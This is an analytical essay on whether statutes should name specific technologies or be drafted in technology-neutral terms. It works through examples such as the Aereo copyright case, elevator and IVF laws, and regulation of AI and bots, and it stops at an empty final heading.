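# Arguments for technology-specific legislation over technology-neutral drafting

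## What makes a statute technology-neutral or technology-specific

A technology-neutral statute describes conduct, effects or duties without naming a technology, so that it also covers later inventions. A technology-specific statute limits its scope to a named technology, technical feature or technical measure. US copyright law is neutral where it restricts copying by any method "now known or later developed", while a law about video cassettes is specific. Legislators are usually advised to draft neutrally because technology changes faster than they can amend their laws. For example, *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (Cooper, 2026) discusses the 1986 US statute on the privacy of electronic communications and argues that this area of law needs technology-neutral rules. Some legal scholars think the advice to draft neutrally is sometimes wrong.

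Most laws fall somewhere between technology-specific and technology-neutral. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) illustrates the range with four rules for a park: no AK-47s, no guns, no weapons, and no activities that might hurt others.

The ban on AK-47s is easy for visitors to follow and for a warden who can recognise the rifle to apply, but it lets visitors bring any other rifle. The ban on guns covers those rifles and firearms that nobody has designed yet, though it leaves some doubt about air pistols and starting pistols. The ban on weapons adds knives and crossbows, but makes it unclear whether visitors can bring a bread knife in a picnic basket. The last rule covers a drone flown low over a playground, and whatever replaces drones, but its wording doesn't settle whether it also covers a rough game of football. Each broader rule leaves more of the decision to the warden or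 the judge.

"Neutral" and "specific" are relative terms. A ban on guns is specific compared with a ban on weapons, but neutral compared with a ban on AK-47s. A single sentence of a statute can also combine specific and neutral language. Birnhack (2012) gives the example of the US Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which protects records of what people rent and watch. It applies to suppliers of "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual material", a named technology followed by an open-ended phrase. In 2012 a federal court relied on the open-ended phrase to apply the act to online video. Other statutes use a specific trigger for neutral duties. Some laws on frontier AI, for example, impose broadly worded obligations once training computation reaches a set amount.

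### Precision and breadth are separate choices

Legal theory has an older distinction that looks much like the park scale. A rule fixes the answer in advance, as a speed limit does. A standard states a test, such as reasonable care, and leaves the answer to whoever judges the case. Birnhack treats the two distinctions as one, with neutral laws equivalent to standards and specific laws to rules. Crootof and Ard reject the equation, and their two counterexamples are enough to defeat it. The town of Ossining, New York, has a law telling people who use leaf blowers to "exercise courtesy" and take reasonable steps to limit the nuisance. It names a machine and is still thoroughly vague. An ordinance against noise above 50 decibels between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. names no machine at all, and a sound meter can settle any argument about it. Adding the two ends of the park scale gives all four combinations:

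| | Fixed rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Names a technology | No AK-47s in the park | Leaf-blower users must exercise courtesy |
| Names no technology | No noise above 50 decibels at night | No activities that might hurt others |

A neutral law that is vague may only need more precise wording, which does not always require naming a technology. This matters because vagueness is a common complaint against neutral laws. The decibel limit also shows that reach and clarity do not always conflict, as they did in the park example. It covers machines that nobody has invented yet and is still clear, because noise is easy to measure. When a harm cannot be measured this way, as with a loss of privacy, a legislature has fewer ways to make a law clear, and naming the technology is one of them.

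The choice between one broad law and several narrow ones is also separate from the choice between technology-neutral and technology-specific drafting. Ohm (2025), in *Focusing Privacy Law*, uses "omnibus" for a privacy law that regulates almost all commercial actors and types of information, on the model of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Ohm would keep such laws as a floor and add narrower ones, which need not mention any technology. A legislature can narrow a law by industry, as the US Congress did in 1996 with HIPAA, the health privacy statute that binds health-care providers, health plans and clearinghouses. It can also narrow a law to a sensitive category of information. Illinois protects biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and faceprints, and Washington State protects health data, both with little regard to what kind of company holds them. Or it can regulate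 a particular use. Ohm's example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which is both narrow and technology-specific. As passed, it gave developers and deployers of "high risk AI systems" a duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

HIPAA's coverage depends on who holds the information, and it leaves out most of the companies behind today's fitness watches, sleep monitors and period-tracking apps. The law has aged badly even though it names no devices. Ohm counts this as a reason to stop writing privacy laws by industry. It is also a reason to doubt that leaving out the names of devices is enough to make a law durable, since an old list of industries can make a law as outdated as an old list of devices can.

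### What neutrality is for

People who ask for neutral laws want several different things from them. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, took the slogan apart, and later writers commonly cite four aims from that analysis:

- regulating the effects of what people do, whatever means they use;
- treating online and offline conduct alike;
- not favouring one technology over another that has similar effects, such as one kind of electronic signature over its rivals;
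- future-proofing, which means writing a law so that it keeps working as technology changes, without amendment.

A law with a neutral aim may need wording that singles out a technology. Craig points out in *Technological Neutrality*, a chapter on Canadian copyright law, that if two technologies differ in their effects, a law may have to treat them differently to produce the same result. Craig gives the regulation of broadcast content as an example of a rule that might hamper a new technology. A decision not to extend those rules to the internet singles out a technology by name, but someone who wants the law to leave innovation alone can defend it as neutral.

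The ambiguity mattered in *Robertson v Thomson* (2006), a case Craig discusses, in which freelance authors objected to a newspaper putting their articles into an electronic database. All the judges of the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that copyright should be "media neutral", but they disagreed about what counted as the same activity in a new medium. The majority thought the database had broken the newspaper up into separate articles, so the publisher was reproducing the freelancers' work and not its own paper. The dissenters thought it was the electronic equivalent of stacking old issues on a shelf.

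The argument over specific drafting is mainly about the last aim on the list, future-proofing. Koops also concludes that neutrality matters most as a technique of legislation, and describes it as a trade-off: a statute should be abstract enough to outlast particular technologies but still give people enough legal certainty. The right level of abstraction depends on the goal of the law, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty, and how much room there is to interpret the text. Koops does not rule out naming specific technologies, and one proposed solution is to mix abstract and concrete rules and evaluate them periodically.

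### How a law comes to miss its purpose

A rule is under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose covers. Crootof and Ard cite the US Audio Home Recording Act, a law on digital music copying. Its drafters did not expect people to keep music on computers, and the act left out recordings saved to a hard drive. MP3 players copied music to and from hard drives, so the act did not cover them, and it was a dead letter less than six years after Congress passed it.

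A rule is over-inclusive when it applies to cases outside its purpose. Some American elevator regulations required building owners to have, or at least provide for, an operator in each elevator. That made sense for safety when a person had to work the controls by hand. Passengers now press a button, but some of these regulations were still in force when Crootof and Ard wrote.

Specific laws can leave gaps or cover too much, as these two examples show. Neutral laws are less likely to leave gaps but more likely to cover too much, because their general words still apply after the facts have changed. Whether a law seems to have either problem depends on what one thinks it was for. For example, someone who thinks Congress meant to regulate only dedicated recording machines will see no gap in the recording act.

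Lyria Bennett Moses wrote that "Language cannot be completely technology-neutral" in a study of how the law responded to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the fertilising of human eggs outside the body. In 1984 the Australian state of Victoria passed an act on IVF whose wording turned out to ban GIFT, a procedure in which a doctor places eggs and sperm in the woman's body so that fertilisation happens there. Parliament amended the act three years later. A new act in 1995 used a much broader definition, covering the transfer of eggs, sperm or embryos to "the body of a woman". This definition still depended on pregnancy happening inside a woman's body, so the act would not have applied to growing an embryo for long in an artificial womb until a further change in 2003.

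A legal term can become unclear when technology changes even if it names no technology, as "embryo" did in Britain. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 banned one method of cloning, which replaces the nucleus of a cell in an embryo. The ban did not cover a newer method, which puts the nucleus of a human cell into an unfertilised egg. The act also required a licence to create an "embryo", but it defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete", and the newer method involves no fertilisation. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that "where" referred to a stage of development and not to a process, so the product of cloning was an embryo and its makers needed a licence. Bennett Moses notes that nobody could be sure of that until the judgment.

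Birnhack goes further and calls technology-neutral legislation largely "a myth", arguing that legislators always have some picture of technology in mind. Laws that require truck drivers to stop and rest, an example from Crootof and Ard, assume a driver who gets tired. "Myth" is too strong if it suggests that the choice of words makes no difference, since the Victorian act of 1995 plainly covered more than the act of 1984. But the examples do show that general wording can hide an assumption about technology that specific wording would have made explicit.

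### The claim in dispute

If every statute is specific to some degree, a drafter must decide how specific to be on a given subject. The critics claim only that specific drafting is sometimes better than neutral drafting, so neither a neutral law that has worked well for a century nor a specific law that failed in six years refutes them. They object to legislators presuming that a law should be neutral before asking what it is for. Birnhack grants that neutral drafting may be a worthy goal, but suggests that a narrower text is preferable when a restrictive law might discourage speech or innovation, or when a technology's path is still hard to foresee, as nanotechnology's was in 2012.

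Much of the disagreement is about whether legislatures update their laws. Both sides know that a specific law will develop gaps. A gap does little harm, and may even lead to a better law, if the legislature revises the law within a few years, but a gap that is never addressed becomes the policy without anyone having voted for it.

The two sides also disagree about who makes better decisions when a new technology appears, a legislature writing a new rule or courts and agencies applying an old one. Someone who trusts legislatures both to act in time and to decide well will lean towards specific drafting, while someone who trusts them to do neither will want neutral laws. The choice is harder when a legislature would decide well but may act late or not at all.

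## The case for technology-neutral statutes

Defenders of neutral drafting begin with the slowness of legislatures, since a gap in a statute stays open until somebody amends it.

### What neutral wording gains

The best-known advantage of technology-neutral statutes is that they leave fewer gaps. Crootof and Ard explain that when a new device appears, a judge, regulator or company can extend a neutral rule by analogy, comparing the device with the things the rule already covers and applying the rule if they are similar enough. This matters most where a gap would mean no law at all. On one view of international law, a rule binds only the states that have agreed to it, so satellites and later cyberoperations raised the question of whether any existing law applied to them. Broad wording in an old rule makes it easier to argue that the rule covers a new technology.

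Writers on AI make the same argument about definitions. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends that a legal definition describe what a system does rather than how it works, because the methods change quickly. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) praises the definition in the European Union's AI Act because it will still cover any system with the abilities it lists, even if the types of AI change.

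Neutral wording also saves legislative time. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a count of 1,000 AI-related bills introduced in American state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025. No legislature can write a careful statute for every new product and keep them all up to date. But some of the work saved is only passed on to others. Dickinson quotes the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, who pointed out that fixed rules cost more to write, because the legislature has to work out the answers in advance, while open standards cost more to apply, because lawyers and courts have to work them out later. A vague neutral law is therefore cheap only if disputes are rare, and becomes expensive when thousands of companies need advice on it every year. A neutral law with a fixed test, such as a decibel limit, takes more work to write but leaves less for lawyers to work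 out.

Equal treatment of competing products would be a reason for neutrality even if legislatures acted quickly. Rwanda's rules for civilian drones set a safety threshold and let companies decide how to meet it. A government taking this approach can limit how long a drone takes to stop without specifying the braking equipment. If the rule named a particular braking system, anyone with a better one would have to wait for an amendment, and manufacturers might keep using the named system simply because the law named it. Neutral wording doesn't guarantee equal treatment, though, because a rule still favours one design if no other existing design can stop in the time allowed.

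Broad wording can also help legislators agree on aims when they disagree about details. Crootof and Ard's example is the proposal that all use of weapons should remain under "meaningful human control". Governments disagree widely about what that requires of an autonomous weapon, but the phrase may still give them some common ground. Somebody will still have to settle the disagreement when a real weapon has to be judged.

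Finally, a neutral law can serve as a temporary rule while little is known about a technology. Legislators who suspect that the technology is dangerous, but don't know how dangerous, can ban plainly harmful conduct, collect evidence, and write detailed, technology-specific rules later. They may never write those rules, however. Crootof and Ard warn that an existing broad law can make new legislation harder to pass, because legislators think they have already dealt with the subject and don't want to reopen an old compromise.

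### Evasion, and the advice to regulate verbs

A law that names a device gives sellers a reason to redesign it. Suppose a town wants quiet before seven in the morning and bans "backpack leaf blowers with petrol engines". A seller can mount the same engine on a small wheeled frame, and the machine is no longer a backpack blower, though it is just as loud. If the town adds wheeled blowers to the ban, the seller can bring out a garden vacuum with a reverse switch. Each redesign is cheap, while each amendment takes another round of hearings. A limit of 50 decibels would apply whatever the machine's frame or name, so a seller with a louder machine would have to make it quieter.

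*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) cites the European Union's legislation on genetically modified organisms as a real example of a specific law that encourages this behaviour. It uses the legal scholar Dan Burk's term "perverse innovations" for the resulting products, which obey the text of a rule but defeat its purpose. The argument is strongest when the harm is measurable. If the town had banned "unreasonable noise", the seller could have left the machine unchanged and argued about what was reasonable. A drafter can also make evasion harder while still naming the device, by adding "or similar machines", much as the Video Privacy Protection Act did for video cassettes.

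Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, favour neutral drafting because they doubt that "robot" or "AI" has a right definition, and they expect even thoughtful definitions to soon become too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. Their advice is to "regulate verbs, not nouns", meaning behaviour instead of objects. They say that California defined "bot" so broadly in a law on social media that a person with a smartphone might count as one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* similarly describes how a definition based purely on automation would cover vacation responders, scheduled tweets and the voice-to-text programs that some disabled people use. A law against deceiving people about who is speaking to them would not apply to any of these.

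A law that regulates behaviour can still assume that the actor is human. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards presume that only humans drive, and Casey and Lemley warn that such rules could keep the best drivers off the road. The rules that make truck drivers stop and rest make the same assumption.

Casey and Lemley accept that some laws will have to distinguish robots from other things. They would have courts do this case by case using six functional criteria, a method they call "Turing's Razor." If a written definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and treat it as short-term. Some critics of neutrality want something similar but would give more of the work to legislatures.

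### Dickinson's defence of general law

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, asks why legislatures should write new statutes for new technologies at all. His article describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate against it. The Catholic Church at first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art". After Protestant reformers used it to spread their ideas, the Church required approval before publication and drew up an index of prohibited books. The English Crown found the press useful for proclamations but later licensed printers and appointed censors. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned of a "brain-rot contagion" spread by magazines. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, a Senate subcommittee held hearings, and publishers adopted a restrictive code to head off federal regulation.

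The elevator is the example most relevant to drafting. Elisha Otis demonstrated a safety brake in New York in 1854 by standing on a raised platform while an assistant cut the rope. Three years later a department store in the city installed a passenger elevator, then removed it because customers refused to ride it. When accidents led to lawsuits, courts mostly applied the ordinary law of negligence and asked whether the owner had taken reasonable care. Legislatures added detailed statutes anyway. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute. Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m.

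Dickinson's history is selective, and it is better evidence against legislating in a panic than against naming a technology. He chooses episodes in which the fear looks foolish now, and doesn't weigh them against cases in which a new statute dealt with a real danger. He acknowledges that early hoists fell when their ropes failed, and some of the elevator statutes required safety clutches, but he gives no accident figures to show whether those laws saved lives. The printing and comics examples are also weak evidence about neutral wording. The Crown punished sedition under general laws too, and extending censorship to handwriting would not have made it better.

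The stronger part of the article is its defence of tort, contract and fraud law, which courts developed long before the technologies they now apply it to. Taking someone's property by force is wrong whether the robber uses a sword or a 3D-printed gun, and the law of conversion and assault need not mention either. Dickinson tests this idea on harder cases.

Defamation by a language model is one case that existing law fits well, because the injury to a person's reputation is the same whoever or whatever wrote the statement. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been to prison for bribery. Dickinson follows the legal scholar Eugene Volokh in arguing that existing defamation law can deal with this, because it requires publication of a false and damaging statement with some degree of fault, and has never required the defendant to have composed the words. Dickinson cites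 a 1983 Georgia case about a phone book that printed a repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". On this reasoning, an AI company is liable if a defective design led to the false statement, or if the company learns of the statement, has a chance to correct it, and keeps publishing it.

Accidents involving AI systems are harder. If a self-driving car crashes because of a design flaw, product liability law applies, and if a human driver was careless, negligence law does. But a car may swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and nobody may be able to trace the error to any particular decision. Dickinson lists several ways in which courts could respond:

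- They could leave the loss with the victim, who has failed to prove that anyone was at fault.
- They could make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault, as the law already does for manufacturing defects.
- They could presume carelessness and require the defendant to disprove it. Lawsuits over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars went ahead in 2013 although the plaintiff's expert could not identify a precise software bug.
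- They could adopt a test proposed by Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for everyone doing the same task, human and AI.

Diamantis's test shows how a neutral standard can become stricter without amendment as safer technology spreads. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humans drive 90% of the miles and cause 10 injuries per million miles, while AI systems drive the rest and cause 2 per million. The average, weighted by miles driven, is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so a system that causes 4 injuries per million miles passes. If AI systems later drive 90% of the miles at the same injury rates, the average falls to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the same system fails.

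Dickinson doesn't choose among the four responses and says that many solutions could work. But the responses can give opposite results for the same injured person. A court could use existing law to decide the case, but it would still have to make a policy choice that no legislature had made.

On deception, Dickinson mainly discusses "dark patterns", website designs that push or trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A fake countdown timer, for example, is a lie told to make a sale. Fraud law already covers such lies, and so does the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which now bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in American commerce.

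Dickinson's argument about deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, is different and weaker. Several states have passed deepfake laws, including Arizona, which requires a disclosure on deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election. Dickinson says nobody knows whether the benefit of fewer deceptive advertisements outweighs the loss of political parody that people no longer dare to make. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that existing law covers the harm. Fraud law compensates people who lose money because they relied on a lie, and a voter deceived by a fake video usually hasn't lost any money. The candidate might sue for defamation, but probably not until after the election.

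Dickinson only partly supports technology-neutral drafting. He wants legal change to be "rare, modest, and general", and he approves of broad statutes that courts can develop as they do judge-made law. But he objects to most new technology statutes however they are worded, partly because he thinks lobbyists shape them and legislators know too little to write them well. He criticizes general privacy laws in California and Europe, for example, though they are not tied to any one device. He also cites the US Copyright Act of 1976 as an attempt at neutral drafting that video recorders and streaming undermined. Someone proposing a new neutral privacy statute could use his arguments for general wording, but he would probably oppose the statute.

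### What the case assumes

All of these arguments depend on later interpreters extending old words sensibly. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 gives reason to doubt that they will. Congress wrote it to punish people who broke into computers, and made it an offence to access one "without authorization" or to exceed "authorized access". A later amendment extended it to almost any machine connected to the internet. As computers spread through offices, employers and prosecutors argued that people who broke a workplace computer policy had committed a federal offence. Appeals courts disagreed about this for years. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for personal reasons had not violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database.

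Dickinson discusses the act among the dangers of technology-specific legislation, and it does name computers. But its problems came from its general wording about authorization, so it counts at least as much against broad drafting. The Supreme Court adopted a narrow reading 35 years after the act was passed, yet new disputes keep arising. Truth on the Market's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* discusses Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose AI agent browses websites on a user's behalf. Congress had no view in 1986 on whether a shopper may send software to an online store that doesn't want it. A federal judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the act and granted a preliminary injunction, and the case went to an appeals court.

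The case for neutrality also assumes that the values behind a law stay fixed while the technology changes. Dickinson relies on the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who argues that changes in society seldom call for changes in basic legal principles. That is plausible for fraud and assault, but less so for property. An old doctrine gave landowners the airspace above their land "up to the heavens". Its wording was technology-neutral, but it would have made flying over private land a trespass. When aeroplanes arrived, American courts decided that air travel mattered more than a landowner's full control of the sky, and they abandoned the doctrine. One court dismissed it in 1923 as the product of "an age of primitive industrial development".

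The portable camera led instead to legal protection for a new interest. No court had recognised a general right to privacy when Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for one in an article that drew on the law of defamation and property. Courts and legislatures later adopted the idea. Dickinson could fairly count this as general law growing in the way he recommends, but an earlier statute written to protect only reputation and property would not have covered privacy, however neutral its wording.

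## How neutral wording moves policy choices to courts and agencies

When a legislature uses a broad term, a court or agency later has to decide whether it covers a technology that did not exist when the law passed. Critics of neutral drafting argue that this decision is often a policy choice, and that the legislature has delegated it.

Crootof and Ard give an example from negligence law. A company can now alter or switch off an internet-connected household appliance remotely, and someone harmed as a result may sue. With no established duty to apply, a judge would compare the company to a familiar kind of business. It can take control of property, as a repossession agent does, and cut off a service, as a public utility does. It also somewhat resembles a landlord. The scope of its duty to customers depends on which comparison the judge chooses.

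The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. A court has to apply a general term to a technology that the legislature did not foresee.
2. The text does not settle the case, so the judge compares the technology with something whose legal position is already clear.
3. More than one comparison is plausible, because each picks out some features of the technology and ignores others.
4. The comparison that the judge picks decides who wins.
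5. The judge has therefore made policy, after people have already built and sold the technology, though the judgment reads as an application of the old law.

Step 3 does not hold for every invention. Robbery with a 3D-printed gun is clearly robbery, whatever analogy one chooses. Crootof and Ard also point out that a rule's purpose limits which features count. Cars and wagons both have four wheels, which may matter to a rule on axles but not to a speed limit. The argument applies to less clear cases, where the parties know that the choice of analogy can affect the outcome. Crootof and Ard describe a "battle of analogies" in which each side promotes the comparison that suits it. After a crash, for example, "driverless car" suggests that the responsible person is missing, while "self-driving car" suggests that the vehicle acted by itself and draws attention away from the manufacturer.

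They conclude that choosing between neutral and specific law is partly choosing whether lawmakers or interpreters will decide how the law applies to future developments. Birnhack (2012), in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, similarly writes that neutral drafting "shifts some power from the legislature to the courts". He adds that the legislature makes the general rule in advance, and courts fill in the details afterwards, one case at a time. The text of patent law, for example, covers inventions of every kind, but courts apply it from the perspective of a hypothetical person with ordinary skill in the relevant field, so in practice the law differs between fields.

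Birnhack does not think this division of labour is always bad. It has kept patent law usable for two centuries, and each judgment makes the law more predictable for the next company. The first company to reach court has no earlier judgment to rely on, and it may lose its business in the case that clarifies the law for later companies.

A court that declines to extend a law still makes a policy choice, because declining also decides who wins. One example is the film studios' suit against Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. In the early 1980s, while the case was in the courts, Congress considered bills to legalise home taping, then knowingly left the decision to the Supreme Court by waiting for its ruling. Although the Court remarked in 1984 that "it is not our job to apply laws that have not yet been written", its ruling for Sony settled the policy on home taping.

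Other choices are hard to see because they lie in a law's assumptions. Birnhack works backwards from a statute's text to the technology it assumes. He found the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive more neutral than he had expected, but it still assumed that one organisation collects personal data, stores it in a large database, uses it, and passes it to another. That sequence makes it fairly easy to say who is responsible at each stage. It fits less well when users of a social network post information about one another. A regulator who has to say which of them is the collector is making a decision that the drafters never considered.

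### What the Aereo case decided

*American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 2014, closely matches the sequence the critics describe. Aereo charged a monthly fee for watching broadcast television over the internet, without a licence from the programmes' owners. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber picked a programme on the website, a server assigned them an antenna, tuned it to the broadcast, and saved a copy in a folder reserved for them. A few seconds later, the system began to stream the copy. If two neighbours watched the same programme, Aereo used two antennas and made two copies.

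Aereo chose this wasteful design because of the wording of the Copyright Act. The act gives copyright owners the exclusive right to "perform the copyrighted work publicly", which includes transmitting a performance "to the public, by means of any device or process". Aereo argued that each of its streams went to one person from that person's own copy, so it transmitted nothing to the public. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 2013.

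Before the Supreme Court reached the word "publicly", it had to decide whether Aereo performed anything at all, or only supplied equipment to subscribers who did. It had three comparisons to consider:

| Comparison | Who proposed it | What it stresses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home antenna and video recorder | Aereo | The equipment only responds to the subscriber's commands | Only the subscriber performs, and Aereo does not infringe |
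| Cable company | The majority | A business carries broadcasters' programmes to paying customers | Aereo performs, and infringes without a licence |
| Copy shop that gives its customers a library card | The dissent | The customers choose what to copy | Aereo is not directly liable |

Six justices decided that Aereo was like a cable company. Writing for the majority, Justice Stephen Breyer conceded that the text of the Copyright Act alone did not clearly show when a company performs and when it merely supplies equipment, so he relied on the act's history. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had ruled that early cable systems, which picked up broadcasts with well-placed antennas and sent them to homes by cable, did not "perform" the programmes. Congress rewrote the act in 1976 largely to reverse those rulings. Breyer thought Aereo was overwhelmingly similar to those cable systems. The one real difference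 he saw was that Aereo's equipment stayed idle until a subscriber clicked, which neither subscribers nor broadcasters could see.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought the difference was decisive because subscribers chose the content when they clicked. According to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, he wanted a clear test based on whose deliberate act caused the performance, and thought the majority's rule, based on resemblance to cable, was too broad to be useful.

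The principle of neutrality could not settle this disagreement, because a judge on either side can claim to be treating like technologies alike. Sag, in *Aereo, Copyright, Technological neutrality, function v. effect*, notes that Aereo is a retransmission service if judged by its effect and a remote video recorder if judged by how it functions. Denny Chin, an appeals judge who looked at the effect, had called the system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance".

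The copyright scholars Menell and Nimmer (2014) defend the majority. They argue that the dispute was between judges who read only the text and judges who try to carry out what Congress intended, and that the second group rightly won. If they are right, Breyer was following a policy choice that Congress made in 1976, and the critics have picked a poor example. Their argument answers the critics well on the narrow question of whether a business that sells retransmitted broadcasts should need permission, since Congress had dealt with nearly the same business.

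Later events weaken this answer. In 1976 Congress made cable companies liable but also gave them a compulsory licence, which lets a company use copyrighted works without the owners' consent if it pays a fee that the government sets. After losing, Aereo argued that it must then be a cable system and applied for the licence. The US Copyright Office refused because it believed the licence did not cover retransmission over the internet. A court ordered Aereo to stop, and it filed for bankruptcy. The blog Copyhype reports that a federal appeals court later took the same view of the licence in a case about FilmOn, another internet service.

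A court found Aereo similar enough to a cable company to infringe copyright, but an agency found it too different to qualify for the cable licence. Both decisions are defensible, because the performance right is worded broadly and the licence is defined narrowly. But Congress had given cable companies a duty and a licence together, and it never voted to impose the duty alone on a company like Aereo. The court and the agency produced that result by interpreting separate sections of the law.

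The majority also limited its ruling to the case before it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) noted that the opinion expressly left cloud storage undecided but hinted that many such services were lawful. Limiting the ruling was prudent because the case concerned antennas, but it meant that a company storing customers' recordings on remote servers still had to invest before knowing what rule would apply.

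### Greenberg's objections and Linford's answers

Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) makes the fullest case that neutral copyright law conceals policy choices. He names four problems: prediction, penumbra, perspective and pretense. Linford's *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (2016) summarises the argument and accepts most of Greenberg's criticism, but doubts his solution.

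The present act gives owners the right to copy, distribute, adapt, perform and display their works with any technology. Greenberg would replace this with a single right to exploit a work economically in listed categories of technology, such as devices for recording audiovisual works, "like video cassette recorders or cameras", and devices for sending such works to the public, such as broadcast or cable. The right would also cover new technologies that an expert agency judged substantively equivalent to those listed. The maker of a technology that fitted no category would usually pay for a compulsory licence at a rate set by the agency, and the copyright owner could not shut the technology down.

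Under this scheme, the agency would have decided whether Aereo's warehouse was equivalent to cable. If the agency had decided it was not, Aereo could have stayed in business by paying the fee.

Greenberg argues that legislators can foresee neither new inventions nor the harm of applying old rights to them. A farmer can imagine a sharper plough, but not the combustion engine. Even the people with the most at stake guess badly, as the studios did when they fought the Betamax and later depended on income from prerecorded cassettes. A legislature that extends its rules to everything "later developed" therefore accepts harm it cannot estimate.

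Linford agrees that Congress predicts badly, but replies that a list of categories would tie the law even more closely to old devices. The Copyright Act already has provisions of this kind, including one that lets small businesses play the radio to customers if they use a single receiver of a type commonly found in homes. Congress wrote that description before wireless speakers existed. Linford adds that copyright owners would bear more risk under Greenberg's plan, because they might have to wait for an agency to confirm that they had a right at all. This reply does not refute Greenberg's objection, because it shows only that the proposed list has a similar weakness.

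The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked what a rule against "vehicles" in a park would cover. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a pushchair falls in what Hart called the penumbra, where the word might or might not apply. Greenberg argues that the penumbra of a neutral law grows as the law ages, because new technologies raise questions the drafters did not think possible, such as whether thousands of private transmissions add up to a public one, and because legislators who believe a law is future-proof see no need to revise it. A rule against skateboards would have a smaller penumbra and more obviously need updating.

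Linford asks whether the skateboard rule covers a Segway, the two-wheeled electric vehicle, or the hoverboard from *Back to the Future*. A statute that named several categories would have an unclear edge around each one and gaps between them, which Linford calls a "plethora of penumbrae", so a judge would still have to decide whether the law covers the new technology.

This is a strong reply to Greenberg's scheme, mainly because the scheme covers equivalents as well as the listed technologies. To decide what counts as equivalent, a judge must again choose an analogy, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary. A closed list would leave the judge less to decide. Crootof and Ard mention a 1916 federal case from Montana, in which the court held that a statute allowing officials to seize wagons used to carry liquor into areas where it was banned did not apply to an automobile. The court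 still had to interpret the word, and could have relied on the law's purpose instead, but the narrow noun made the cautious answer easier to reach. As a result, the law was under-inclusive until the legislature acted.

Specific wording reduces delegation but does not end it, because even narrow statutes can leave courts with hard questions. Birnhack describes Israeli judges trying to apply a 1979 law on secret monitoring to email, and asking when an email conversation is complete. Greenberg's separate claim that neutral wording discourages revision depends on how legislatures behave. Linford thinks Greenberg undermines this claim himself by describing how often the copyright industries have persuaded Congress to add technology-specific provisions.

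Breyer looked at what Aereo delivered to its customers, while Scalia looked at how the system worked inside. Linford says neither seemed to notice that they were using different frames. Greenberg's other example is three music-sharing services, Napster, Aimster and Grokster. They all let people download music without paying, but the courts held them liable on different legal grounds, partly because the services had different designs.

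Craig finds the same split in Canada. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court held that the digital copies a broadcaster makes while preparing a licensed broadcast engage the reproduction right like any other copy, because the statute's words apply whatever the technology. In an earlier case about song previews, the court had also relied on neutrality, but in the sense of equal effects. It refused to count the total number of previews a service had streamed because doing so would put digital services at a disadvantage.

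Linford replies that the split would continue under Greenberg's plan. An official comparing a new device with a video recorder could still look at either how it works or what it produces, and the phrase about equivalents gives no guidance on which to use. Linford seems right about this. A legislature could reduce the problem by adding a sentence that tells courts whether to judge a service by its effect on the market or by its design. Greenberg accepts that this would help, though he expects some of the problem to remain. Such a sentence would make the law more precise without naming any technology, so the perspective problem gives little support to technology-specific drafting.

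Greenberg's last objection is that neutrality is a pretense, because automatically extending old rights to new technology protects the businesses that grew up around those rights and burdens newcomers. A post from Duke University Libraries suggests that litigants invoke neutrality when it suits them. Publishers who sued Georgia State University over electronic course readings argued that copyright was neutral between paper and screen. In Aereo, where neutrality seemed to favour the newcomer, Ralph Oman, a former head of the Copyright Office, argued on behalf of copyright owners that new technologies should be presumed illegal until Congress had examined them.

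Linford replies that Congress said openly in 1976 that it wanted the Copyright Act to extend to new technology, and a House report referred to devices "not yet in use or even invented". Linford thinks it is a mistake to expect a law that applies equally to every technology to be neutral about values as well. The opposite rule would not be neutral either. If owners had to petition Congress or an agency about each invention, the law would favour new entrants over copyright owners and over older technology companies that had paid for their licences. Linford says Greenberg may have shown that Congress chose badly, but that the Constitution allows it to do so.

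Linford is more persuasive on the charge of concealment, at least for this statute. Congress openly chose a general principle, but that principle did not determine how to treat a warehouse of individually assigned antennas. The appeals court and the Supreme Court reached opposite answers under the same text. Voters who disliked the outcome could hardly blame a Congress that had sat almost forty years earlier. The hidden-choice argument still applies to these later decisions, which look more like technical readings of a verb than like policy.

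### Who would decide instead

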